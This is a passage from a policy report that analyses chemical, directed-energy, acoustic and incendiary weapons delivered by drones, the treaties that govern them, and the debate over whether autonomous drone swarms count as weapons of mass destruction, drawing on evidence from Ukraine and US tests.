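The third incident report has the best evidence that a drone was used. On 28 February 2025 a Ukrainian soldier near Mariivka intercepted the video signal of a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by watching its camera feed. He recognised power lines across the Dnieper River and realised the drone was heading for his position. His commander shot at it, and it crashed and burned. Soldiers found two gas grenades at the site. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) records CS or related compounds in both grenades, and one of the two laboratories also found a very low level of CS on the drone's frame. That trace is weak evidence by itself, because the drone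 had burned close to the grenades, but it is consistent with the video and the soldiers' accounts.

The OPCW has confirmed CS in five of the thousands of incidents that Ukraine alleges, and has named no perpetrator. Its first report did "not seek to identify the source or origin of the toxic chemical", as quoted by SpaceWar. Russian diplomats complain that the OPCW still exceeded the rules, because they believe technical assistance under the convention does not include interviewing witnesses and conducting an investigation, TASS reported.

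### Ukraine's case against Russian forces

On 17 November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation of the Illinka incident and blamed Russian forces. According to Quell, it was the first investigation to connect a confirmed sample to the Russian military. The investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which they say shows the grenade falling from the drone. They identified the drone as a Mavic 3, a commercial camera drone, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026). The OPCW's staff judged that Ukraine's procedures for handling the evidence were consistent with their own standards, but the OPCW has still not independently determined who was responsible.

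Tarabrin claims that the 79-page report depends on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). If Tarabrin were right about the post, the laboratory results would stand, but the link to Russia would be weaker. On 25 November, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called for an end to the use of toxic chemicals and for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators (The Straits Times, *Dozens of countries call on Russia*).

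People appear to have operated all of these drones. The drone near Mariivka was sending back the kind of picture its pilot would use to steer. Ukrainian prosecutors allege that a Russian colonel's troops dropped at least seven chemical grenades on his orders between September 2024 and January 2025. They have named him as a suspect, but no court has tried the case. Tribunal for Putin's *How Russia Uses Chemical Agents Against Ukrainian Military Personnel* likewise describes Russian personnel dropping a gas grenade from a drone in May 2026. None of these accounts mentions software choosing a target. The war in Ukraine is good evidence that small drones can carry an irritant, but it offers no example of an autonomous chemical weapon.

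### The argument that swarms favour the attacker

Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek, two American specialists in weapons of mass destruction, looked further ahead to drone swarms in a 2018 article for the *Nonproliferation Review*, which they summarised in *Drones of Mass Destruction* for War on the Rocks. They define a swarm as several uncrewed vehicles that share an objective and change their behaviour by communicating with one another, which would exclude the single drones over Ukrainian trenches.

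Kallenborn and Bleek argue that armed forces have mostly neglected chemical and biological weapons because weather and terrain make their effects unreliable and troops can put on protective gear. They expect a swarm to reduce the first problem by gathering and sharing information about local conditions. More selective attacks would also require less agent. Protective gear would help troops less against a swarm because the swarm could combine chemical and conventional weapons, and the gear would slow troops down under conventional attack.

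Kallenborn and Bleek conclude that if an attacker could use these weapons more reliably and selectively, governments would have fewer military and moral reasons to do without them, since much of the moral objection concerns harm to bystanders. More governments might then acquire the weapons. Kallenborn and Bleek do not treat this as inevitable, because law, public opinion and political leaders could hold governments back.

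Swarms could also help defenders search for hidden laboratories after a war, watch borders for smuggling, detect a toxic cloud, map the contaminated area for rescuers and clean it up. Kallenborn and Bleek consider these uses less important than the benefits to an attacker, because chemical and biological attacks are rare and it is uncertain whether reliable detectors can be made small enough for a drone.

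Kallenborn and Bleek reach nearly the opposite view about nuclear weapons. Swarms might help a nuclear attacker by confusing air defences, but better delivery would change little because nuclear weapons already do so much damage. A defence that could stop them would matter far more. Kallenborn and Bleek imagine 100,000 cheap drones forming a dome over an important site, though they admit that a light drone might not damage an incoming warhead.

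### What a swarm would not solve

Cheap drones cannot lift much. Selective attacks partly overcome this limit when the target is a few soldiers in a trench, but an attack on a large area would need many more drones, which would have to survive and stay in contact. Kallenborn and Bleek acknowledge that jamming the signals between drones disrupts a swarm and that an enemy could feed it false information. They also report that analysts disagree about whether swarms will be cheap.

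Better information before an attack does not give the attacker control over where the agent spreads afterwards. In 1968, specialists testing nerve agent at an American site in Utah, under no pressure from an enemy, released a cloud that the wind carried to a nearby farm, where it killed thousands of sheep. Public anger helped bring about the review in which the Nixon administration ended the American biological weapons programme. A contagious disease is even harder to confine because infected people can carry it far beyond the area that drones have surveyed. The claim that swarms would make these weapons discriminate is therefore much weaker for contagious agents than for a short-lived irritant.

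A government with a drone swarm would still have to make or obtain the agent, store it safely and hide the work from inspectors and foreign intelligence services. Armed groups face the same obstacles with fewer resources. Tear gas is the exception because manufacturers produce it openly for police forces. This may be one reason it is the agent that laboratories have confirmed in Ukraine, although they have tested too few incidents to tell how typical it is.

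Explosives are a strong alternative to chemical weapons because they are legal against military targets, take effect at once and work whether or not the enemy has masks. By Ukraine's count, soldiers needed medical care in only about one in five of the alleged chemical incidents. The gas was useful mainly because it exposed them to other weapons. This supports Kallenborn and Bleek's point about combining chemical and conventional arms, but it also suggests that the chemical plays a secondary role. An army with enough explosive drones may gain little from adding a poison that brings sanctions and an international investigation.

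The war in Ukraine offers more support for their worry about norms. Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans said in 2025 that Russian use of chemical weapons was becoming "more normalized, standardized, and widespread", according to The Star. If so, the norm is weakening even without swarms. On the other hand, dozens of governments objected even though the grenades in the confirmed cases landed on or near military positions, so their objection cannot have been only about harm to bystanders.

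### The chemical and biological conventions

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless its owner intends it for a use the treaty permits, such as industry, medicine or law enforcement, and holds only types and quantities that suit that use. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. Under it, a government cannot escape the ban by inventing a chemical that is not on the treaty's lists.

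The definition also covers munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals. A gas grenade for battlefield use can meet that test, but an ordinary camera drone does not meet it just because it could carry one. The treaty separates capability from purpose, which the American agencies failed to do in Iraq.

The convention bans the use of riot control agents "as a method of warfare" but does not define the phrase. This leaves some room for dispute over whether, for example, guards may use them against a riot in a prison camp. Using them to drive enemy soldiers out of a trench in order to shoot them is clearly banned.

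The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use them for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. A drone designed to spread disease would therefore violate the treaty even before it was loaded. The convention has no inspectorate like the OPCW, so nobody has a standing right to examine a suspicious aircraft or laboratory. According to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space*, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General in December 2024 to collect governments' views on strengthening the convention, including whether an international agency for biological safety and security was feasible.

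Both bans apply to autonomous platforms because the treaties bind states in all circumstances. A swarm's release of an agent would be unlawful even if it were perfectly accurate or a commander personally approved every release.

### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction includes them, but no treaty specifically bans states from possessing or using them. The United States and the Soviet Union proposed one in Geneva in 1979, but the negotiations never produced an agreement. A 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism makes it a crime for individuals to use radioactive material to cause death or serious damage, but it does not govern the actions of armed forces in an armed conflict.

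The general law of war still applies. Contamination can outlast the battle and harm whoever lives on the land, so a commander would struggle to limit the effects to a military target. The contamination would also hinder the attacker's own troops if they advanced. Kallenborn and Bleek include radiological weapons in their subject but do not argue separately that swarms would improve them. The military attraction is not obvious.

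### Proving who sent the drone

Autonomy could make the bans on chemical and biological weapons harder to enforce. Near Mariivka, the Ukrainian soldier learned where the drone was going by watching its video signal. A drone that found its own target would not need to transmit video. There would be no pilot to identify, and perhaps no order naming the trench it attacked. Investigators might recover a stored route or target profile from the wreck, but only if the electronics survived. In the Mariivka case, the OPCW received a burned frame, the remains of four motors and some damaged electronic parts.

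A government might also blame a malfunction if an autonomous drone released a chemical where nobody had told it to. That could obscure who was responsible for that strike, but it would not explain why anyone had put a chemical weapon on the drone.

The OPCW can name perpetrators in some cases. Its Investigation and Identification Team, created for Syria, concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW noted in its March 2026 statement that the team had found that only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled the airspace there. Britain now wants the OPCW to independently identify those responsible for chemical weapons use in Ukraine, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Control of the airspace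 would be much weaker evidence in Ukraine, because almost anyone can buy a drone such as the Mavic 3, while few armed forces own helicopters.

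## Laser, microwave, acoustic and incendiary weapons on drones

Lasers, microwave emitters and acoustic devices stay on board, so the platform has to power and cool them every time they fire, unlike a gas grenade, which does its harm after leaving the drone. Incendiaries need almost no power or cooling from the aircraft, and small drones in Ukraine already drop them, whereas American forces mostly fire their anti-drone lasers from vehicles and ships.

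### How lasers and microwaves disable a target

A high-energy laser heats a small spot on the target until a part such as a wing, motor or camera fails. A high-power microwave weapon emits a wider cone of energy that disrupts or destroys electronics, so one pulse can stop several drones. Sayler, DiMascio and colleagues write in *Department of Defense Directed Energy Weapons* (2024) that both types could cost less per shot than missiles and keep firing as long as they have power. Rain, fog and smoke can shorten their range.

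Pentagon briefing documents cited by Sayler and colleagues suggest that a laser of about 100 kilowatts (kW) could stop drones, rockets and mortar shells. A laser of about 300 kW could also stop small boats and cruise missiles flying across the beam, and a megawatt laser might stop ballistic missiles. Experts disagree on these thresholds, and lasers of around 20 kW have since shot down small drones. The Pentagon planned to have 500 kW lasers by fiscal year 2025 and megawatt lasers a year later, but the strongest laser it reportedly demonstrated in June 2026 had 300 kW.

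### The White Sands tests of 2026

On 7 and 8 March 2026, the US military and the Federal Aviation Administration tested a truck-mounted laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The weapon, the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser (AMP-HEL), uses the LOCUST laser from the American company AeroVironment. Officials brought the test forward because two incidents with counter-drone lasers in February temporarily closed airspace in Texas, according to DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026).

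The testers measured the beam's effect on stand-ins for aircraft, checked the automatic shut-off and studied the danger to aircrews' eyes, Army Technology reports. *High-energy laser system tested for counter-UAS operations by AeroVironment* (Taylor, 2026) cites the company as saying that the laser engaged both stationary and flying targets. The shut-off also had an unplanned test when a commercial aircraft bound for Albuquerque crossed within one degree of the system's line of sight. The system was tracking a simulated threat without firing, and the laser shut itself off, DroneXL (2026) reports. That is encouraging, but one airliner cannot show how reliably the shut-off would detect a low helicopter or a glider.

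On 23 June the Pentagon demonstrated several weapons at White Sands for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Laser Wars' *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth* cites unnamed sources who listed lasers of 20, 50 and 300 kW and two microwave weapons. *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* (Lopez, 2026) quotes Hegseth as saying that a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted and eliminated" incoming threats.

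Taken literally, Hegseth's description fits his own department's definition of an autonomous weapon. But Lopez, writing for the Pentagon's news service, does not give the number of targets or the power levels, or say whether an operator approved each shot or could stop it. A month earlier, the Army Secretary had used a game controller to fire a LOCUST laser on the same range, so a person still fires at least some of these lasers.

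### Demonstrators and weapons in service

The US Navy installed its first operational laser on the USS Ponce in 2014. The LOCUST laser has the best claim to regular use today. Laser Wars reports that American forces first sent it overseas in 2022. In August 2026, troops on the Mexican border used an AMP-HEL to stop three drones they believed belonged to drug cartels. The first laser kill that the US military acknowledged was a friendly-fire incident on the same border that February.

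LOCUST, firing from the deck of an aircraft carrier on 5 October 2025, also destroyed every drone sent against it, according to New Atlas' *LOCUST laser weapon scores 100% kill rate in US Navy trials*, which relies on the manufacturer's account. New Atlas gives the output as over 35 kW, whereas Laser Wars gives 20 kW for the laser in the AMP-HEL. They may be describing different versions.

In September 2026 the US Army gave AeroVironment a $464.8 million contract for more than 26 units of the LOCUST X3, a new model of counter-drone laser. Officials hope to have the first one ready for use by early 2028, according to *US Army targets 2028 for first high-energy laser counter-drone weapons* (Bernstein, 2026). The Army's chief engineer for directed energy would like to keep the first unit for tests and training, but told Bernstein that any capable counter-drone system "tends to get deployed somewhere".

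The programmes for larger American weapons are less advanced. The Army will keep its 300 kW laser as a single prototype and then drop it in favour of a new joint system, according to Meta-Defense's *The US Army suspends the IFPC-HEL system* (2026).

| Weapon | Reported power | Recent result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCUST, earlier versions | 20 kW, or over 35 kW | Stopped three drones at the border, August 2026 | In service in small numbers |
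| LOCUST X3 | 30 kW class | A prototype destroyed eight targets in October 2026 | First delivery due by September 2027 |
| DE M-SHORAD laser | 50 kW | Four went to the Middle East command for testing in 2024 | Prototypes |
| IFPC-HEL laser | 300 kW | Took part in the June demonstration | One prototype, no plan to buy more |
| Joint Laser Weapon System | 150 kW planned | Contracts in July 2026 | In development |
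| Leonidas microwave | No figure available | Took part in the June demonstration | Six prototypes, no plan to buy more |
| MQ-9 laser pod | 25 kW planned | Parts tested, no complete flight test by spring 2025 | In development |

Other countries are at a similar stage. Britain plans to install its DragonFire laser on a destroyer in 2027 and is considering a land-based version, according to *UK Eyes Ground-Based Role for DragonFire Laser Weapon After Counter-Drone Naval Trials* (Servaes, 2026).

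### Putting the beam on an uncrewed aircraft

Only the last weapon in the table is meant for a drone. No public evidence shows that any armed force has a high-energy laser in regular service on an uncrewed aircraft. The United States has had trouble with airborne lasers even on crewed aircraft. In 2010 a laser in a converted Boeing 747 destroyed ballistic missiles in flight, but the Pentagon cancelled it the next year because of cost and technical problems, according to Keller's *The US military wants a fleet of missile-killing laser drones* (2026). The Pentagon later cancelled SHiELD, another airborne laser programme (Naval News, *MQ-9B Shown with Airborne Laser at Sea Air Space 2025*, 2025).

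The American company General Atomics is developing a laser pod for the MQ-9, a large drone that already carries missiles. The company told Naval News that the basic laser can be scaled up to 300 kW or more, but that the aircraft's payload limits it to about 25 kW (*General Atomics Confirms Drone-Killing Air-to-Air Laser is in Development* (2025)). The head of the Missile Defense Agency told Congress in April 2026 that his agency was focusing on an uncrewed aircraft for its own directed-energy weapons. Keller found no money explicitly assigned to this effort in the early budget documents.

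Microwave weapons have come closer to use on drones. One of the weapons in the June demonstration was a microwave version of Raytheon's Coyote, a small expendable aircraft that flies out to meet hostile drones. Getting close helps because the strength of the beam falls with the square of the distance. In October 2012, Boeing and the US Air Force flew a preprogrammed, non-autonomous missile with a microwave emitter over a test range in Utah, where Boeing said it knocked out computers in target buildings.

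### What one laser shot demands

An example shows why small drones do not carry these lasers. Suppose a 20 kW beam must stay on a target for five seconds, and the laser turns a quarter of its electricity into light. These are round figures and do not describe a particular weapon.

- Energy in the beam: 20 kW × 5 s = 100 kilojoules (kJ)
- Electrical power needed: 20 kW ÷ 0.25 = 80 kW
- Waste heat: 80 kW − 20 kW = 60 kW
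- Electricity used: 80 kW × 5 s = 400 kJ, or about 0.11 kilowatt-hours

The total energy is only about what a large laptop battery holds, but the aircraft must release it in five seconds. The laser also produces 300 kJ of waste heat, enough to warm a litre of water by about 70°C, which the aircraft must absorb or shed before the next few shots. Peak power and cooling therefore constrain a small platform more than stored energy does.

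Batteries can solve part of the problem. An aircraft generator with 10 kW to spare would need 40 seconds to replace the energy from one shot, but a battery could store that energy beforehand and release it quickly. General Atomics uses battery packs for this, with an optional second pod for longer operation. However, batteries add weight and don't remove the heat. The version of LOCUST tested at sea weighs 1,542 kg, far more than the camera drones over Ukrainian trenches can lift.

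### Seconds to respond

A laser has to keep its beam on a moving spot, which no one can do by hand, so software already does the tracking. Large numbers of targets create pressure to let software fire as well. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers a kilometre in 33 seconds. With the five-second beam above, a laser could stop at most six drones in that time, even if it switched between them instantly. If an operator took three seconds to approve each shot, it could stop four. A cruise missile at 250 metres per second would leave less time, crossing five kilometres in 20 seconds.

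A commander could still authorize the weapon to defend a set area for a period of minutes, and an operator could watch the engagements and halt them. But the operator would have little time to notice a mistake, and a laser with enough electricity can keep firing at false alarms long after a missile battery would have run out of missiles. The friendly-fire incident on the Mexican border shows that even a drone can be hard to identify correctly.

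Automatic defence is legally easier to justify against objects than against people. An incoming missile is a military objective, and destroying it does not count as civilian harm. It cannot surrender or be wounded, and the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering does not protect it. An attacker who targets people must spare anyone who is surrendering or incapacitated, so a machine would have to judge behaviour as well as appearance. The ICRC's proposed rules are also stricter for weapons that target people.

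Anyone using these weapons to defend against objects must still consider falling wreckage, a beam that misses and continues across the sky, and the chance that a drone belongs to a journalist or a farmer. The small boats on the Pentagon's list of targets for a 300 kW laser would often carry a crew, so burning a hole in one could be an attack on people even if the software recognised only a hull.

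### When a laser blinds someone

CCW Protocol IV, adopted in 1995, prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. The ban covers blinding of the naked eye and of eyes with corrective lenses. States that have joined the protocol also may not transfer such weapons to anyone.

A counter-drone laser whose reflection blinds a pilot does not fall under this ban, because Protocol IV excludes blindness incidental to legitimate military use. States must still take all feasible precautions against blinding people, including training. On an autonomous laser, some of these precautions would have to be in the software, such as limits on where it may fire and a shut-off like the one at White Sands. A commander who knew that the shut-off often failed to detect helicopters, and used the laser near them without other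 safeguards, would have trouble claiming to have taken all feasible precautions.

Design is the harder issue because it includes the software. The same anti-drone laser would go from lawful to banned if programmers trained its software to find faces and burn the eyes.

Protocol IV allows lasers that attack optical equipment, even though a soldier looking through a magnifying sight may be blinded in one eye. An autonomous laser that searched for the glint of glass might be unable to tell an unattended camera from a rifle scope with someone behind it. The blindness could still count as incidental, but this would be harder to argue if the designers expected most of the targets to be scopes in use. Dazzlers, which are meant to cause temporary glare, must measure distance reliably because a beam that is safe far away may cause lasting injury up close.

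The CCW applies in armed conflict, so Protocol IV does not by its own terms govern a laser used for ordinary border policing, where aviation safety rules and human rights law matter more.

### Heat beams and loudspeakers

The US Active Denial System is a microwave weapon that heats the outermost layer of skin with millimetre waves, causing a burning pain that makes people move out of the beam within seconds. The US military took a truck-mounted version to Afghanistan in 2010 and brought it home without using it. There is no public record of a version in service on an uncrewed platform. The full-size transmitter has an output of around 100 kW and would face the same power and cooling problems as a laser on such a platform.

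The Pentagon's non-lethal weapons office has reported more than 13,000 exposures of volunteers and only two injuries that needed medical treatment, including an airman's second-degree burns in a 2007 test. This is good evidence that a brief exposure is usually safe for a healthy adult who can step aside, but much weaker evidence about a packed crowd in which people cannot see where the beam is coming from or get out of its way.

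Acoustic devices are simpler. The best known is the Long Range Acoustic Device (LRAD), which projects speech or a piercing tone in a narrow beam. The US Navy wanted a way to warn off approaching boats after the 2000 attack on the USS Cole, and police forces later bought LRADs. In open air, sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. A device that produces 150 decibels at one metre would therefore produce about 110 at 100 metres, which is very unpleasant. Someone standing next to it could lose hearing almost at once.

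Police have used drones with loudspeakers to give orders to people, notably during the 2020 pandemic, but a drone with a loudspeaker is not necessarily a weapon. A small aircraft would struggle to carry a powerful acoustic array, and would have to fly close to people to use a weaker one. An uncrewed boat or ground vehicle could carry a larger device more easily. Either would need to control its distance from people, because a tone that serves as a warning from far away can injure someone at close range.

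### Fire dropped from drones

Uncrewed incendiary weapons are older than modern drones. In 1944 and 1945 Japan released more than 9,000 balloons carrying incendiary and explosive bombs, relying on the wind to take them to North America. One bomb killed six people in Oregon. In September 2024 Ukrainian units published videos of small drones flying along tree lines and pouring out thermite, a metal mixture that burns at very high temperatures. Journalists called them "dragon drones", and Russian forces soon showed similar ones. The aim was to burn away the vegetation that hid soldiers and equipment, and to frighten the soldiers into moving. The low, deliberate passes suggest that pilots were controlling the drones, and the videos contain no evidence that software chose the targets.

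CCW Protocol III regulates incendiary weapons but does not ban them. It covers munitions primarily designed to set fire to objects or burn people through a chemical reaction in a substance delivered to the target. This definition includes thermite dropped from a drone but not a laser that starts a fire or Active Denial, because neither delivers a substance. The protocol also excludes munitions whose incendiary effect is incidental, such as flares and smoke shells.

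The rules depend on how the fire arrives:

- **Air-delivered weapons:** states may never use them against a military objective inside a concentration of civilians, such as a town, a camp or a column of refugees.
- **Other incendiary weapons:** states may attack such an objective if it is clearly separated from the civilians and the attacker takes all feasible precautions to limit the fire to it.

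Russia and Ukraine have both accepted Protocol III, which allows incendiary attacks on forests when combatants use them for cover. A thermite drop on soldiers in a tree line with no civilians can therefore be lawful, subject to the general law of war. The ICRC's study of customary law sets a stricter rule, allowing incendiary weapons to be used against people only when no less harmful weapon could feasibly disable them. In an inhabited village, the protocol would ban the same drop even if the drone hit exactly the right building. The United States has reserved a right to make such attacks when it judges that they would cause less civilian harm than the alternatives.

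A ground robot with a flame weapon would fall under the protocol's looser rule for incendiary weapons that are not air-delivered. A drone that drops its charge clearly delivers it by air. Because the protocol does not define "air-delivered", a government might argue that an incendiary drone that dives into its target is more like an artillery shell than a bomber, but the drone still flies to its target. Human Rights Watch and other critics object to the distinction because weapons used from the ground cause burns that are no less severe. Small drones strengthen the objection, because a hovering drone can be far more accurate than a salvo of ground-launched incendiary rockets.

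The main problem for an autonomous drone is the concentration of civilians. A forest that was empty at launch may be sheltering refugees an hour later. Software trained to find armoured vehicles might not detect them under the trees, and even if it did, no one could recall a fire that was already spreading.

### Whether "less lethal" makes autonomy acceptable

Supporters of less-lethal weapons argue that if a machine wrongly identifies someone as an intruder, a few seconds of pain are better than a bullet. They also say a robot guarding an ammunition store can wait longer than a frightened sentry before using force, because nobody dies if the intruder destroys the robot. These arguments are strongest at a fenced site with clear warnings and an easy way out, where nearly everyone who stays has chosen to ignore the warnings.

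When a beam weapon is used on a crowd, the harm depends on how far away a person is, how long the beam stays on them and whether they can leave. A machine may misjudge all three. The software could mistake a child, someone in a wheelchair or a person pinned against a barrier for someone refusing to obey, and might then keep the beam on the people least able to escape it.

Pain can also be used to coerce people, even when it leaves no injury. In 2010 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department planned to try a smaller heat beam on jail inmates, and the American Civil Liberties Union called it tantamount to torture. Police must be able to justify force as necessary and proportionate against each person they use it on. When a machine heats everyone in a street because a few people threw stones, no one has made that judgement for each person, and peaceful protesters may stay away the next time.

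Governments have shown interest in using these weapons on crowds. A National Guard officer told Congress that a military police officer had asked whether the Guard had an Active Denial System or an LRAD before federal forces cleared protesters from near the White House in June 2020. Defence officials called the question a routine equipment check. In Belgrade, protesters alleged that the authorities had used a sonic weapon on them, which the government denied. In April 2025, the European Court of Human Rights told Serbia to prevent the use of such devices for crowd control while it considered the case.

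In war, a less-lethal weapon can make soldiers easier to kill. A heat beam could force them out of cover, as Ukraine says Russian tear gas does. The Pentagon's autonomy directive exempts some non-lethal systems from senior approval, but only when they use non-kinetic force against equipment. Extending that exemption to force against people would require evidence from realistic crowds, including people who cannot move away. The published Active Denial trials on volunteers do not provide that evidence.

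## Whether a large drone swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

A drone with an ordinary explosive charge is a conventional weapon. Zachary Kallenborn, who had studied chemical and biological swarms with Philipp Bleek, argued in 2020 that enough such drones, working together and choosing their own targets, would be a weapon of mass destruction (WMD). His claim depends on what counts as a swarm, and most attacks that journalists call swarms are simpler than the kind he describes.

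### Swarms and salvoes

Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, keeps his earlier definition with Bleek of a swarm as drones that share an objective and adjust their behaviour by communicating with each other, whether they fly side by side or miles apart. He uses "drones en masse" for many drones that people coordinate, either live or by programming them in advance. The more than a thousand drones that drew pictures in the sky for the 2018 Winter Olympics were not a swarm, because each followed its own program without communicating with the others.

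A swarm can reassign a lost drone's task, and its operator does not have to steer every drone. But preprogrammed drones, unlike a swarm, have no links between them for an enemy to jam.

Some weapons coordinate with very little communication. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, Russia's V2U attack drones have wings of different colours, and each colour corresponds to a target's priority. If the second drone sees the first miss, it takes over that target. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and draw the others after it.

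A swarm need not be an autonomous weapon. A person can choose the targets while the drones work out routes and timing among themselves.

### Whether armed swarms have fought

Russia raids Ukrainian cities with hundreds of Shaheds, long-range attack drones of Iranian design. Crews load each drone's route before launch, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) finds no public evidence that Shaheds redistribute targets after losses, and classes the raids as mass attacks rather than swarms. It also doesn't count Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones in June 2025, as a swarm, because the coordination came from human planning.

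Israel's operations in Gaza in May 2021 are the usual candidate for the first use of a drone swarm in combat. Kallenborn, writing for the Modern War Institute, called it a true swarm whose drones made collective decisions, though he conceded that little is known about it. *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021) described small aircraft "all communicating with each other" to locate targets and direct airstrikes. But in a Times of Israel passage quoted by Legal Insurrection, each quadcopter watched its own patch of land, while other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the launch sites. According to the Straits Times, it is unclear how the drones communicated. There is only weak evidence that this was a reconnaissance swarm, and even less that it was an armed one.

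Ukraine has used small coordinated groups of drones. The head of the Ukrainian-American company Swarmer told AFP that its early swarm technology had been in combat since April 2024, with people choosing the targets (The Standard, *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*). The Straits Times describes one such group, a scout and two bombers under a single operator, and reports company tests with up to 25 drones. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a related cargo delivery system in which the operator flies each drone manually for the last few minutes.

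The V2U is the strongest candidate for an armed swarm that selects its own targets. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, cites Ukrainian analysis of intercepted drones that lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. She concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous system and kept developing it despite civilian casualties. The technical evidence comes from Russia's enemy, though, and does not show that V2Us attack in large groups.

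A Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, claims that ten autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls them a small swarm and notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. In the remarks quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy describes drones with no connection to their operators but does not mention them communicating with each other. If they did not, they were separate autonomous weapons operating in the same area rather than a swarm.

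Nobody has publicly documented an attack by hundreds of armed drones that coordinated and chose their own targets. Estimates of the harm such an attack could do are therefore projections.

### Kallenborn's argument

Kallenborn wrote his study for a US Air Force research centre, partly in response to *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which tiny drones hunt people by facial recognition. He does not claim that every swarm is a WMD. His subject is the armed, fully autonomous swarm, meaning one that moves and selects targets by itself. The argument has four steps:

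1. A swarm can grow until it is able to cause mass casualties, wherever one sets the threshold.
2. At that size people cannot direct every attack, so software has to select the targets.
3. Software cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants.
4. Mass harm and indiscriminate harm are the main reasons for treating WMD separately, so such a swarm belongs with them even if it carries only explosives.

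### Scaling up the harm

A simple calculation shows how much the first step depends on defences:

Hits = drones launched × share that arrive × share of arrivals that hit someone

The shares in this table are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Drones launched | Share that arrive | Share that hit | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defences | 1,000 | 90% | 50% | 450 |
| Strong defences | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
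| Strong defences, people under cover | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 20 |
| Strong defences, larger swarm | 10,000 | 10% | 50% | 500 |

Against the strong defences, the attacker would need 9,000 drones to do what 1,000 could do against no defences. This assumes that the defences stop a fixed share of the drones, which is not always true. If the defenders run out of ammunition after stopping 800 drones, 200 drones from a swarm of 1,000 will arrive and 100 will hit, while 9,200 from a swarm of 10,000 will arrive and 4,600 will hit. Kallenborn's case is strongest when defenders run out of ammunition, because every drone beyond the first 800 gets through. Jamming can reduce the advantage of adding drones, since breaking the links between them might disable much of a swarm regardless of its size.

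Real attacks with large numbers of drones have killed far fewer people than the undefended case would suggest. On 16 April 2026, Russia launched nearly 700 drones and dozens of missiles at Ukrainian cities, killing at least 18 people and injuring more than 100, according to CounterVortex's *Ukrainian robots break through Russian lines*. Even if the drones caused every death, they killed fewer than three people per 100 drones. The attack shows that a large launch does not guarantee mass casualties, but its death rate is a poor guide to an attack on a crowd, because Russia mixes decoys into its raids and was not sending each drone after a person.

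Kallenborn expects swarms to be highly effective against infantry and unprotected civilians, but poor strategic deterrents, because guns, jammers, nets and other defences make the result uncertain. *In Defense of 'WMD'* uses a baseline of 1,000 drones, each with about as much explosive as a hand grenade, a threshold he admits is arbitrary.

His evidence that swarms can grow this large is weaker. Writing for the Modern War Institute, he cited displays by the technology company Intel, which flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But the Olympic display, also by Intel, was preprogrammed, and flying many drones on fixed paths does not show that they can coordinate. The Pentagon's best-known swarm test, announced in January 2017, used 103 unarmed microdrones. Verbruggen (2021) points out in *Drone swarms* that small, cheap drones have little room for sensors, processors and radios,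 and that most swarm research is done in simulations or laboratories. The first step is plausible for a future swarm, but no existing swarm is known to meet it.

### Whether size requires autonomy

Kallenborn reasons that operators already struggle with a few drones, and that assigning an operator to each of tens of thousands would be impractical. Autonomy would also let the swarm react faster and keep fighting if the operator died. But governments may still reject autonomy for fear of losing control of the weapon, so he considers fully autonomous swarms plausible but not inevitable.

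The Shahed raids show that an attack can be very large without software selecting any targets. People choose the coordinates beforehand, which works against buildings but not against individuals who move around.

One operator can also select targets for several drones at once. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes a demonstration in Maryland by the company Auterion, in which an operator marked five points on the image of a tank and pressed one button. Five drones carrying chalk then flew 200 metres and struck it. If choosing each target took ten seconds, one operator would need almost three hours for 1,000 targets, but 20 operators would need about eight minutes. That might be fast enough for a planned attack on parked vehicles, but it would be too slow for a swarm chasing people through streets. Ten seconds may also not be enough to judge whether an attack is lawful.

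Only some large attacks therefore require full autonomy. Kallenborn's classification would exclude a huge human-directed attack on an apartment district, even if it killed more people than an autonomous one.

### Telling civilians from combatants

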